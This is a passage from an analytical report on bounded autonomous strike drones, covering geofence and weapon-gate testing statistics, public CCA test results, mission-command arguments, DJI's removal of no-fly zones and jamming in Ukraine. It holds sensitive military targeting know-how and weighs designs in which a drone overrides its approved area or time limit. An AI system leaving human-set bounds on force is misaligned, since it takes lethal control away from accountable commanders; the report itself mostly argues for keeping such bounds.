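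The distances allow for position error. The patrol's rule requires the aim point to be at least 150 m inside the edge, but the drone may be wrong about its position by up to 30 m. If a target were 140 m inside, the drone could measure 170 m and fire even if the software that checks the rule worked correctly. At 110 m it can measure at most 140 m, so it should always refuse to fire. The time cases assume a missile that takes 10 seconds to land.

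To check whether the drone attacks only its permitted target class, testers have to collect objects that resemble a radar, and they may not think of the one that fools a learned classifier. This test depends more than the other tests on the testers' imagination and on their knowledge of what civilians in the district drive.

### What 300 clean trials establish

Suppose the drone completes 300 independent trials without crossing its geofence. If it had a 1% chance of crossing in each trial, the probability of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. Testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 1%. For any series of trials without a violation, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials.

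A 1% chance of crossing the fence on each flight may be too high. At that rate, a patrol of four drones would have a 3.9% chance of at least one crossing, and over 25 patrols the chance would reach 63%. Lowering the ceiling on the per-flight chance to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean trials. If one of the 300 trials fails, the ceiling rises to about 1.6%. Engineers can fix the fault, but they cannot count the other 299 trials as a clean record, because those trials tested the old version.

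The trials also have to be independent. Suppose testers fly the drone 30 times on each of ten days, and each day's wind determines whether it stays inside its boundary. They then have closer to ten trials than 300, and ten trials without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 26%.

The result applies only to the tested conditions, in about the proportions tested. If satellite navigation failed in 30 of the 300 trials, the ceiling for flights with failed navigation is about 9.5%. If all 300 took place in summer, they provide no direct evidence about snow. Simulated trials are evidence about the real drone only to the extent that the simulation matches it.

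The same arithmetic applies to target recognition. If the classifier examines 300 different civilian vehicles typical of the district and flags none, its false-flag rate is probably below 1%. That result could help justify the smaller patrol, with 40 civilian vehicles, but would be far too weak to justify the original patrol, with 400.

### What DARPA and the US Air Force have made public

Public accounts of American drone programmes contain little about how often a drone breaks its limits while out of contact.

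The most relevant flights were probably those of CODE (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment), a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. In tests announced in 2018 at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, a mission commander supervised a group of drones at first. When communications degraded or failed, the drones continued the mission without live human direction and responded to unexpected threats. The flights are evidence that drones can continue without a communications link, but not that they stop when they should, because DARPA's announcement gave no rates for leaving a permitted area or choosing a wrong target.

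The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are jet drones that will fly with crewed fighters. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025. Anduril announced the first flight of its YFQ-44A that October, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)*.

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* describes a test sequence much like the one the patrol needs. The YFQ-44A first carried inert weapons so that testers could check its handling. They then used a simulated environment to check that the aircraft carried out operators' commands to the weapon precisely. Finally, in July 2026, it fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert.

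The YFQ-44A fired its first AIM-120 AMRAAM at a digital target. Trevithick (2026), in *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*, quotes Anduril's account that the software took in a target track, an operator ordered the attack and the aircraft fired. The shot tested the chain from order to launch, but it could not test whether the drone's sensors would tell a real target from something else. Stassis (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*, reported on 1 December that the YFQ-42A had also fired at a digital target.

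An Air Force general said the July tests confirmed that the aircraft could carry out the steps of an attack "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". These parameters may be bounds as this report uses the term, but the U.S. Air Force did not say what they were, or whether they included an area, a time limit or a cap. It did say that only a human operator decides to release a weapon, and that the operator keeps command and control of the aircraft at all times. By that description, the CCA does not do what the patrol's drones would do. In the announcement, the Air Force did not say what happens to an attack if the link fails after the order.

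Other tests reveal more about swapping software and giving orders than about staying within limits. In February 2026, a program called Sidekick controlled the YFQ-42A for more than four hours while a person on the ground sent commands. General Atomics said the aircraft carried them out "with high accuracy", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software*, but that is not an error rate. The YFQ-44A switched in flight between two companies' autonomy software (Cranny-Evans, 2026, *Anduril's YFQ-44A completes test flight with Hivemind from Shield AI*). By June, six vendors were competing to supply such software, according to the Air Force Materiel Command. Test results for one program do not carry over to another, so an air force that can change the software flying the mission has good reason to keep the limits in a separate monitor.

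The Air Force has also moved the aircraft beyond pure flight testing. In an April exercise at Edwards Air Force Base, operators uploaded mission plans from a rugged laptop and sent new orders in flight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force’s Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA*. MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise* describes a later exercise at Creech Air Force Base that also tried out a faster process for operational testing. In October, Singsit (2026) reported in *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* that the Air Force had demonstrated control of a YFQ-44A from an F-22. All of this is useful practice for crews who will one day have to enter limits correctly, but it depends on a link to the aircraft.

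The most informative public result is the crash of a YFQ-42A shortly after takeoff on 6 April 2026. The autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, according to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026). Nobody was hurt. Flights resumed on 21 May, after the company changed the software and reviewed the accident with the Air Force.

General Atomics' president said the YFQ-42's new autopilot had made only about 43 flights, compared with nearly 700,000 for the company's standard one (Trimble, 2026, *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*). The older record was of little help because the standard autopilot flies aircraft that do not maneuver hard. One crash in 43 flights is compatible with a crash rate as high as 11%. Engineers have since fixed the fault, so that figure no longer describes the aircraft, but 43 flights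 would have been too few to support a claim of high reliability even without a crash.

Outsiders may learn less about such faults in future. The Pentagon's office for operational testing had 237 to 266 programmes on its oversight list from 2021 to 2024, but the number then fell sharply within a year. Some programmes had finished testing or ended. But Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that staff also told the GAO that cuts had left them with more programmes each and gaps in their expertise on electronic warfare. The GAO found a risk of undocumented shortfalls but did not confirm any. Electronic warfare includes jamming, so the gap in expertise matters a great deal for drones out of contact.

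### A release checklist for the patrol

The checklist below is for the smaller patrol, and both the mission and the evidence are fictitious. *Measurement* means that somebody tested or observed the thing itself. *Inference* extends a measurement to untested conditions. *Judgment* is a decision that a person is accountable for.

| Entry | Evidence | Rests on |
|---|---|---|
| The drones stay inside the geofence | No crossing in 300 independent flights with the link cut, in winds up to 10 m/s | Measurement |
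| They would also stay inside in stronger gusts | Simulation | Inference |
| The weapon gate refuses attacks that are late, outside the area or over the cap | Bench tests on both sides of each limit | Measurement |
| The classifier flags fewer than 1% of civilian vehicles | None flagged among 300 different vehicles in summer | Measurement |
| The same rate applies in this district today | Test vehicles resemble those in surveillance pictures | Inference |
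| Requiring a radar signal prevents most remaining mistakes | Ordinary vehicles do not transmit like radars | Inference |
| The engagement area contains about 40 civilian vehicles | Latest surveillance pictures | Measurement |
| Traffic will not change much within 20 minutes | Pictures from the same hour on earlier days | Inference |
| The software and limits on board are the approved versions | Matching checksums, mission number and date | Measurement |
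| The mission meets the conditions in the legal review | Comparison by the legal adviser | Judgment |
| No feasible weapon would spare civilians better | Options available that day | Judgment |
| Expected civilian harm is not excessive for up to two radars | All the entries above | Judgment |

A strong result in one row cannot make up for a gap in another. For example, three hundred flights without leaving the geofence are not evidence that the drone would not attack a crane.

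Of all the entries, the radar signal most needs better evidence. With a 1% false-flag rate, shape recognition alone would produce a false match on about a third of missions. Release therefore depends heavily on the signal check, and nobody has measured how much it helps. A cautious commander would hold the patrol back until testers had driven ordinary vehicles and civilian transmitters past the drone's receiver.

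The surveillance pictures go out of date fastest. The drones take 25 minutes to fly the 60 km from their base to the engagement area, so pictures taken at takeoff would be older than the 20-minute limit when the drones arrived. The commander should look at new pictures just before the drones reach the area, and only then send the command that starts the countdown. If the link has failed by then, the drones should return to base with their missiles.

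## Deciding how much room to leave for surprises

The smaller patrol is easier to predict than the original one, but easier to escape. Its drones may attack in 40 square kilometres for 20 minutes, so a radar crew can avoid them by driving a few kilometres at the right moment. With wider bounds, the drones would catch more of these radars. But if they recognize radars by shape alone, quadrupling the original box adds about six false detections for every extra radar. The same widening seems much more worthwhile if the drones can reliably check for a radar's signal.

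### How tight limits can fail the mission

Air-defence crews move because staying put can get them killed. A crew that transmits for a few minutes, packs up and leaves at 30 km/h can be 5 km away ten minutes later. If that takes it outside the engagement area, the drones may not attack it, even if one of them has tracked it all the way and only its location has changed.

A new threat may also appear outside the area. Suppose a fifth radar, which intelligence staff had missed, switches on 2 km beyond the edge and starts guiding missiles at a crewed aircraft. A patrol drone near the edge, with a missile that reaches 3 km, might save the crew, but it must hold fire because the radar is outside its bounds. The patrol could even lose a drone because of the geofence, since the best way to dodge a missile might be to cross it.

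Delays can use up the time in which drones are permitted to attack. A headwind of 10 metres per second adds eight minutes to the drones' 25-minute flight from base. If permission to attack ends at a fixed time, 20 minutes after the planned arrival, they have only 12 minutes left when they arrive. A countdown that starts at the last command avoids this problem, but it doesn't help if the aircraft the patrol is supposed to protect take off half an hour late, after the drones' permission has expired.

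An enemy who learns the limits can plan around them. Several patrols that turn back along the same line will reveal roughly where it is, and the memory of one captured drone might too. The enemy could then park a radar 1 km past the edge and, if the missiles it guides have a range of 40 km, lose almost none of their reach. Only the drones' commander has to be able to foresee their behavior, so the planner can partly address this with little effort by drawing several areas, checking each for civilians, and choosing one at random before launch.

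Tight limits can also endanger civilians. Suppose a radar stops beside a bus queue 500 m inside the edge of the engagement area, then drives to an empty field 500 m outside it. The drone is allowed to attack the radar beside the queue but not in the field. A time limit can have a similar effect. If two minutes remain, software designed to complete its mission may fire immediately instead of waiting for the bus to pick people up and leave.

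These are all real drawbacks. The drones could behave exactly as planned and still fail to destroy the radar, and an aircrew could be shot down as a result.

### Officers and governments that want more room

Defense One's *Red Cross Calls for More Limits on Autonomous Weapons* reports that in January 2021 General John Murray, then head of US Army Futures Command, doubted that "any human can keep up with a drone swarm", though he thought a human might have to make the first decision in defending against one. Murray was talking about shooting down machines, which is an easier case than attacking vehicles on a road with civilian traffic.

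Major Curtis Michael goes further towards treating a weapon like a subordinate. In *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, he considers how the US military's approach to delegating decisions might apply to machines. He argues that the military will have to understand trust between people and machines to gain an advantage from combining them.

Several governments want to keep the freedom to decide how much control is enough. In March 2026 the US delegation in Geneva rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the Review Conference's final report that November. The states settled for agreeing to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). India's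 delegate argued in September that states face different security conditions and that any future rules should not impede legitimate research, according to a United Nations transcript.

None of these statements says that a drone should leave its bounds when the plan goes wrong. A commander with complete freedom to set the limits could still set very tight ones, and Turkey's reading of the Geneva text describes something close to a bounded drone. The stronger claim, that the drone itself should sometimes override its limits, has to rest mainly on a comparison with human soldiers.

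### The lieutenant at the bridge

Under mission command, a commander states the purpose of an order and the subordinate chooses the method. U.S. Army doctrine from 2012 describes the aim as "disciplined initiative within the commander's intent". That year General Martin Dempsey, then the most senior U.S. military officer, issued a paper on training for mission command. He wanted subordinates to be able to adapt when they lost contact with their superiors.

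The doctrine assumes that plans will go wrong. The enemy may behave unexpectedly, a route may become impassable, or a unit may use up its supplies too fast. The Lightning Press' *Mission Command*, which summarizes later Army doctrine, says subordinate leaders often understand what is happening in a battle better than their superiors, and should be able to act on events that the initial plan didn't cover.

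Suppose a captain orders a lieutenant to hold a bridge to stop the enemy from crossing a river. The radio then fails, and the enemy starts crossing at a ford 2 km upstream. A lieutenant who stays at the bridge follows the order but defeats its purpose. A good lieutenant moves the platoon to the ford and reports the move when the radio works again. By the same reasoning, a drone sent to destroy radars so that aircraft can pass should be able to follow a radar 1 km past a line drawn that morning.

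But human subordinates work within limits too. According to The Forge's *Mission Command Unfinished Business*, in Australia's version of mission command the superior provides intentions, resources and constraints, and the subordinate must still follow lawful orders. The lieutenant may move to the ford but may not shell a neighbouring unit's sector without coordinating with that unit. An engagement area is more like this restriction than like the order to hold the bridge. A patrol drone that chooses its own route and search pattern inside the area already has much of the lieutenant's freedom.

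The captain also has reasons to trust the lieutenant that don't apply to a drone. According to War on the Rocks, mission command relies on education and shared experience, which officers build through field exercises and practice at making tactical decisions. The captain may have watched the lieutenant handle a dozen similar problems and can guess what will happen at the ford. Michael is right that trust matters, but trust in a drone would have to come from tests, and a thousand flights inside the box are no evidence of how well it would choose targets outside. A court can also try a lieutenant who misjudges the situation, but nobody can hold a drone responsible.

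Better AI might narrow the difference in judgement between people and machines. In Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, Emily Defina, a legal adviser at the ICRC, argues that people can understand unfamiliar situations, changing tactics and the overall goal. An image-recognition algorithm may make mistakes that no human would. Image classifiers are a poor guide to the newest AI models, which are much better at interpreting unfamiliar scenes. Even so, Varella reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in early 2026 that such models were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He said this during a dispute with the Department of War, which wanted Anthropic to relax its terms of use.

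Models have improved since then, and one may eventually infer a commander's purpose as well as a lieutenant does. This would be hard to show for an armed drone, because the surprises that matter most are those that neither the mission planner nor the tester imagined. If a tester can write a surprise into a test, he or she could usually have written it into the mission plan.

### Misread surprises and second chances

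A drone that is out of contact may misjudge whether a surprise has happened. Suppose its commander lets it leave the engagement area whenever its software detects an attack on a friendly aircraft nearby. In 1,000 missions, such an attack occurs 20 times, and the software detects 18 of them. It also gives a false alarm on 5% of the other 980 missions, or 49 times. Nearly three-quarters of the departures would be mistakes, because real emergencies are rare, just as radars are rare among civilian vehicles. The commander would also have little reason to trust the 5% figure, since engineers can measure false alarms only in situations they have thought of.

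The drone may also detect exactly what is happening and still misinterpret it. A column of radar vehicles leaving the box might be escaping, or it might be withdrawing under a ceasefire that began after the link failed. The camera images would be the same in both cases. The lieutenant at the bridge might make the same mistake, but could notice that the enemy soldiers were waving, or send someone to ask.

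Later patrols can often find a radar that an earlier one missed. On the original patrol, if each radar has a 47% chance of still being in the box and the classifier detects 90% of those present, the drones detect a given radar 42% of the time. With two patrols, they would detect it at least once 67% of the time, and with three, 81%. This assumes that each patrol succeeds or fails independently, and that the planner redraws the box from new information before each one.

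That reply doesn't work when there is a deadline. If crewed aircraft must pass the radars in half an hour, a second patrol will arrive too late to protect the aircrew. The commander may have to delay the aircraft or send them by another route. If neither is possible, the military advantage of destroying the radars immediately is much greater, and the commander could reasonably accept a wider search.

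Accountability is the other reason for caution. Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the Geneva talks, told Reuters that some states want new rules because existing law places duties on states and people, not on machines (ThePrint, March 2026). A commander who tells a drone to go wherever its purpose requires cannot say beforehand which villages are at risk, so it is hard to see what judgement the commander has made about them.

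In 2021, Peter Maurer, then president of the ICRC, called for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. Paul Scharre, an American analyst of autonomous weapons, told Defense One that if the ICRC's recommendations gained support, the debate would turn to what "unpredictable" meant. Five years later, states were still arguing about what makes a weapon's effects predictable enough.

The accountability argument is strong against letting a drone improvise but much weaker against giving it a larger area, because a commander with enough time and surveillance aircraft can check 800 square kilometres as carefully as 200. Whether the larger area is worth checking depends on how many radars and civilian vehicles are on the extra ground.

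### Four times the area, four times the traffic

Suppose the patrol searches the original box an hour after the radars were last seen, when each has a 47% chance of still being there. That is roughly the chance if radars leave at random times, after 80 minutes on average, and never come back. At the classifier's usual error rates, the drones detect 1.7 radars on average and wrongly flag 4 civilian vehicles.

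A box four times larger, 40 km long and 20 km wide, might hold all four radars. At the same traffic density, it would also hold 1,600 civilian vehicles.

| Search | Radars detected | Civilian objects flagged | Share that are radars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original box, after 60 minutes | 1.7 | 4 | 30% |
| Larger box, after 60 minutes | 3.6 | 16 | 18% |
| Original box, after 20 minutes | 2.8 | 4 | 41% |
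| Original box, after 60 minutes, signal profile | 1.7 | 0.1 | 94% |
| Larger box, after 60 minutes, signal profile | 3.6 | 0.4 | 90% |

With shape recognition alone, the larger box adds 1.9 radars and 12 civilian vehicles to the detections. Neither box meets even Norway's more-likely-than-not standard, and the larger box falls further short of it.

The larger box looks even worse when attacks are capped. If each of the four drones may attack once, and they attack flagged objects in random order, they will hit on average about 1.2 radars and 2.8 civilian vehicles in the original box, but about 0.7 radars and 3.3 civilian vehicles in the larger one. Giving the drones more room would mean destroying fewer radars, because they would use more of their permitted attacks on civilian vehicles.

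The last two rows of the table assume that the drones identify radars by their signals, that all the radars are transmitting, and that every 200 square kilometres contains two civilian transmitters, each with a 5% chance of matching the profile. Under these assumptions, widening the box gains the same 1.9 radars but adds only 0.3 false detections. This is the best case for leaving more room, and it suggests that a planner who wants a larger area should start by improving the target profile. But the commander still has four times as much ground to check for civilians.

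The drones would also need 83 minutes instead of 21 to make one pass over the larger box. In an hour, they could search at most 72% of it and, with shape recognition, would detect about 2.6 radars and 12 civilian vehicles. To search all of it, the patrol would need more drones or a longer time limit, which would mean relying on older information.

Searching sooner is a better trade-off than enlarging the box. If the drones searched the original box 20 minutes after the last sighting instead of 60, they would detect 1.1 more radars without flagging any more civilian vehicles. A commander with a more recent sighting before launch can therefore give the drones less room.

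These results also depend on traffic being equally dense everywhere. If the extra 600 square kilometres were desert with only 40 civilian vehicles, the larger box would produce 4.4 false detections instead of 16, and 45% of its detections would be radars. A planner should extend the area towards empty ground where the radars might go, rather than equally on every side.

### Designs between rigid and open

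Designs range from rigid ones, which fix one area, one time limit and one list of targets, to open ones, which give the drone a purpose and let it decide when to depart from the plan. Four designs in between leave some room for surprises while people still decide where and when the drone may use force.

**Branches approved before launch.** The commander can authorize more than one plan before launch. A patrol that finds no radar in the main box after 15 minutes, for example, might move to a second area that the planner has also checked for civilians. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes an "advance control directive", through which people authorize a weapon's future actions before deployment, modeled on the medical directive in which patients record the treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. Devitt draws partly on research showing that people who monitor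 a machine for long periods get bored and lose concentration, so a careful decision made before launch may be better than one made by a tired person during the mission.

If there are only a few branches, the commander can examine every one, and the drone's actions stay almost as foreseeable. But three yes-or-no choices create eight possible paths. If testers wanted 300 clean trials for each path, they would need 2,400 instead of 300, although paths that use the same software could share some trials. The drone also has to detect correctly the condition for changing plans, which is easy if the condition is "no radar found after 15 minutes" but not if it is "the enemy has abandoned the area." Branches can also go out of date during the mission, like any other permission given before launch.

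**The bounds for flight and sensing can be wider than the bounds for force.** The patrol could search a strip 5 km wide around the original box but attack only inside the box. A drone could then follow the radar that drove 1 km past the edge and attack it if it came back. Otherwise, the drone would report the radar's position when the link returned, which would give the next patrol better information.

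The drones may attack in the same places as before, so the commander's judgement about force doesn't change. But the flying area would triple from 200 to 600 square kilometres, before subtracting the turning margins, and a drone with a live warhead could crash anywhere in it. Following one radar would also take a quarter of the patrol away from the search. Testers would have to concentrate on the weapon gate, because a drone tracking a permitted target outside the engagement area will meet every condition for an attack except location.

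**Bounds that the drone may tighten but never loosen.** If a drone detects a crowd, it can remove the surrounding ground from its engagement area for the rest of the mission. In mathematical terms, each new engagement area must lie inside the one before it:

*E*₀ ⊇ *E*₁ ⊇ *E*₂ ⊇ …

*E*₀ is the area the commander approved, and updates can only remove ground from it, so no sequence of updates can permit an attack outside it. Testers have to check that the software enforces this rule, which is a much smaller task than predicting every update.

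The drone will miss some opportunities because it cannot undo a false alarm. If each alarm removes 10% of the remaining area, three false alarms leave about 73%. An enemy who learned what triggers an alarm could also set off several on purpose. And a drone that can only tighten its limits can never act against the radar beyond the edge. The design is useful when a surprise makes an attack more dangerous, but not when the surprise creates a new opportunity.

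A human could **renew the drones' permission through brief contact**. The drones would fly to a place where the link works, send what they have seen, and receive a new area or another 20 minutes. This comes closest to giving them a human's judgement about a surprise.

Suppose the link works 15 km from the box. A drone that receives a 20-minute permission there takes about six minutes to reach the box, has almost 14 minutes to search and attack, and needs another six to return for the next permission. It therefore spends only about half of each cycle in the box. Its transmissions may also reveal its position. Each contact has to last long enough for the operator to check new pictures, and testing would have to include interrupted and forged messages.

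The next table compares how each design handles the surprises that critics of tight bounds worry about.

| Design | A radar drives past the edge | An unknown radar appears outside | The mission runs late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid | It escapes | No response | Permission expires |
| Branches | Attack only in a second approved area | Attack only if a branch covers that place | A branch may allow a later start |
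| Wider flight than force | The drone follows and reports it | The drone may detect and report it | Permission expires |
| Tighten only | It escapes | No response | Permission expires |
| Brief contact | An operator may approve a new area | An operator may approve an attack | An operator may extend the limit |
| Open | The drone may attack | The drone may attack | The drone may continue |

Under the open design, the drone responds to everything in the table, including events it has misread. This design is also the hardest to test. The ICRC wants testers to use realistic and variable operating environments, but nobody can say which environments are enough for a drone that may go wherever its purpose requires.

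A planner can combine the other designs. For the patrol, it would be sensible to set a wide area for flight and sensing, a smaller one for force that the drones may only shrink, and one approved branch into a second area. The planner could add renewal through brief contact if the link is likely to come back. The drones still couldn't attack an unknown radar outside both areas if they couldn't reach an operator. The commander should know this before launch, because the loss would be serious if the radar shoots at somebody.

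### Why DJI gave up its no-fly zones

The clearest public example of a company loosening hard limits comes from civil drones. DJI, the Chinese company that makes the most drones, introduced its geofencing system in 2013 to keep owners from accidentally flying into places such as airports and prisons. DJI (2025) announced that from 13 January its apps in the United States would show its former no-fly zones as "Enhanced Warning Zones". Pilots near airspace controlled by the Federal Aviation Administration would receive a warning but could decide for themselves whether to fly.

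DJI gave practical reasons for the change. A pilot with instant approval from the FAA's automated system could still have to apply to DJI, wait for a manual review and obtain a licence to unlock the drone. The company considered such delays unacceptable for public safety agencies doing life-saving work. Its old zones around airports also followed an international template that did not always match the FAA's maps. DJI added that regulators place final responsibility on the operator and had never required geofencing.

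A rescue team waiting for DJI to unlock its drone would have experienced the system as enforcement, although DJI says it has always been a tool for education.

Critics saw more danger in the change. Hunterbrook's *China’s DJI, World’s Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* warned that ordinary owners could now fly over military bases and wildfires, and that hundreds of sensitive sites might need defences against drones. It pointed out that a DJI drone had hit a firefighting aircraft over California days earlier. Because that collision happened before the update, it is not evidence that removing the no-fly zones caused harm.

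DJI reported "no evidence of increased risk" after similar changes in Europe, but it gave no figures. Belgium, France and Germany were among the countries that changed in January 2024, Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg followed in June, and the remaining EU countries were due to change in January 2025. Researchers could therefore have compared the number of flights into restricted zones during 2024 in countries with and without the old limits. Without such a count, DJI's statement is weak evidence that the limits were unnecessary.

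The reasons are more useful than the safety claim. A hard limit based on the wrong map stops legitimate flights, and a slow procedure for lifting it can do harm in an emergency. Both problems could affect the patrol. If two people have to approve an extension of its engagement area, the link may fail again before they finish. DJI could solve its problem by handing the decision to a pilot in contact with the drone, but the patrol has no such pilot.

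### What jamming has changed in Ukraine

Jamming has made autonomy more valuable in Ukraine, though much of the demand is for drones that can navigate or finish an attack without a radio link. Russia attacks Ukrainian cities with Shaheds, which are Iranian-designed long-range drones. The Ukrainian adviser Serhii Beskrestnov says two zones of jamming over Kyiv block the versions that rely on satellite navigation or radio control, but autonomous ones still hit the city, according to UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*. These strikes help explain the demand, but they aren't evidence that the drones can pick out a lawful target, since reaching a large city is mainly a navigation problem.

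Depending on a link can also hurt the defender. By October 2026, Ukraine was intercepting a larger share of jet-powered drones, but disruptions to Starlink, a satellite internet service, threatened that progress, according to Euronews' *Ukraine improves jet-powered drone interception rates, but Starlink disruptions threaten progress* (2026).

Many Ukrainian units have protected the link instead of doing without it. A fibre-optic drone trails a thin cable that carries the pilot's commands and gives an enemy no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that such drones made up 70% of those Ukraine's National Guard used by September 2026, up from about 20%. The change suggests that many units will keep a human in contact when they can do so at a reasonable price.

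Other drones use AI only for the end of the flight. Valle (2026) reported in June, in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, that pilots still flew the drones manually towards the target, and neural networks then recognized objects and steered the last stretch. Valle adds that full autonomy may be technically possible but is hardly desirable militarily. In September, the Ukrainian news agency UNN reported in *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* that AI helps drones and missiles navigate, recognize targets and correct their routes under jamming, but cannot yet fully replace the operator.

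As in Operation Spiderweb, a person still chooses the target. This kind of guidance helps with jamming near the target, but not when nobody has found the target yet. A cable would not help the patrol much either, because it would have to be 80 km long to reach the far end of the box, and four aircraft circling over the same ground could easily tangle or cut their cables. The case for drones like the V2U, which can reportedly select targets by themselves, is therefore stronger for long searches behind enemy lines than at the front.

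None of this experience measures how much tight limits reduce a drone's effectiveness. The National Guard's 70% is the share of its drones that use a cable, not the share that hit their targets. Beskrestnov's account does not compare autonomous Shaheds with narrow limits to those with wide ones. Pilots' skill, weather, targets and jamming strength also vary between attacks, so even reliable hit rates from two units would not isolate the effect of their limits.

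### The trial that is missing

Nobody appears to have published a trial in which the same drones searched for the same kinds of target under jamming, with the limits assigned at random. Testers could run one by driving four radar vehicles and many civilian ones around an empty range, cutting the link, and using inert missiles. Before each flight they would draw lots among the rigid design, the larger box, and at least one design in between. They would then count the radars and civilian vehicles that the drones attacked, and the times the drones correctly held fire.

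The test drivers should choose some of the surprises without telling the planners. Otherwise the planners could write a branch for each one, and the trial would mostly measure how well they had predicted the test events.

If the larger box really raised the average number of radars detected from 1.7 to 3.6, ten patrols with each box would probably be enough to show it. But a design might attack no civilian vehicles in ten patrols and then attack the first beet harvester it encountered, so testers would need many more flights and a much more unusual mix of vehicles to measure the rate of mistaken attacks.
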